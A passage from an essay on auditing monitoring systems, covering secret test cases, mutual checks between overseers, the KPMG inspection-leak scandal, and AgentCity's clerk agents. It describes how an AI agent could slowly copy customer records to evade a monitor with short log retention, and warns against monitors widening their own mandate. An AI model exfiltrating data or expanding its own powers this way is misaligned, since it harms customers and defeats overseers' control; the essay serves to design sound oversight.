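An outside finding does not help much if the company ignores it. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a San Francisco father had taken of his small son's groin for a doctor. Google reported him and closed his account. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022.

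Reversal rates don't measure the violations that a monitor misses, because users don't appeal when no action is taken against them. For example, OpenAI's appeal figures could not have included its decision in June 2025 not to call the police. To estimate both missed violations and false flags, a company has to draw a random sample of cases, including ones that nobody flagged or appealed, and have people judge them without knowing what the monitor decided.

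### Who audits the monitor?

An auditor can test the monitor, but then somebody has to check the auditor, and so on. The chain can stop partly because each further check finds less. If every checker independently misses 20% of a monitor's faults, one checker leaves 20% undiscovered, two leave 4% and three leave 0.8%. A fourth could find at most 0.8%, which may not justify another salary. But if 5% of the faults never reach the log that all the checkers read, adding checkers cannot bring the undiscovered share below 5%.

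Tests with known answers also shorten the chain of monitors, because whoever sets the tests can check the results without a second monitor. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman considers an owner who cannot observe whether a monitor is checking the workers. The owner occasionally asks a worker in secret to shirk, and pays the monitor for reporting it. Since the monitor doesn't know which cases are tests, he has to check all of them. Suppose a check takes a human auditor ten minutes and one case in fifty is a test. The reward for catching a test case then has to be worth more than 500 minutes of the auditor's time, with a deduction for false reports so that the auditor doesn't flag everything.

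The chain can also form a circle, in which each holder answers to another and nobody is at the top. In the company with the copied table, an auditor could plant test cases for the monitor and re-examine a sample of the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer could read the log of which customer records the auditor opened and question any access the audit didn't need. Neither has to be perfectly trustworthy, provided each can detect some of the other's failures and report them to someone who can act.

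In Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity, the people who judge the agents' work also revise the basic rules within which the agents vote on their own. The "clerk" agents that run the legislative process may not vote or own a stake in the economy, and they can't alter the contract that defines their powers. The design still largely assumes that the clerks are honest, a problem the paper leaves for later work. The human branch that judges frozen agents also sets the thresholds for freezing them, so those two powers are not separated.

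Overseers that check one another fail when they start to protect each other. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Its partners then reviewed the files for those audits again. The scheme came to light in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it, and the firm later paid a $50 million penalty. The board's inspections depended on surprise, and people who had recently worked there gave KPMG advance notice. An AI developer's auditor should therefore keep its test cases secret from the team that tunes the monitor, including any of the auditor's former staff who have joined that team.

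Someone outside the oversight system also needs to be able to check it. For a company's internal monitor, that could be a customer with a copy of the log, or a court. A court answers to higher courts and, less directly, to the legislature and voters, who are also the people the monitoring affects.

### What the limits cost

Hiding the score in a sample of cases and keeping a second copy of the log take time and money, but they don't reduce what the monitor detects. The second copy does create another place from which data can leak. People who run monitors are therefore only partly right when they object that every limit makes monitors slower or less able to detect problems.

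Delay matters when an attack can succeed before approval arrives. Elastic's drivers are one example, and a monitor that needed approval to stop an outgoing transfer would be another. Both cases call for a narrow, reversible power like the provisional hold. They don't justify letting a monitor widen its own mandate, because an organisation can usually take a day to decide whether the monitor should have a new kind of power.

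Limits on data make a monitor miss some patterns, and better design can't fully prevent this. An agent that copies 100 customer records a week will take more than 5,000 in a year, but a monitor that deletes its logs after 30 days will never have evidence of more than a few hundred at once. Keeping only a running total for each agent would catch this pattern while discarding most of the detail, but it would miss patterns that nobody had thought to count.

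A strict purpose limit can also keep information from the only person who could have used it. If OpenAI had promised never to share conversations with the police, its staff would not have had to decide whether to report the messages from British Columbia. Such a promise would protect many people who write about violence without ever committing it, but it would occasionally protect someone who does commit it.
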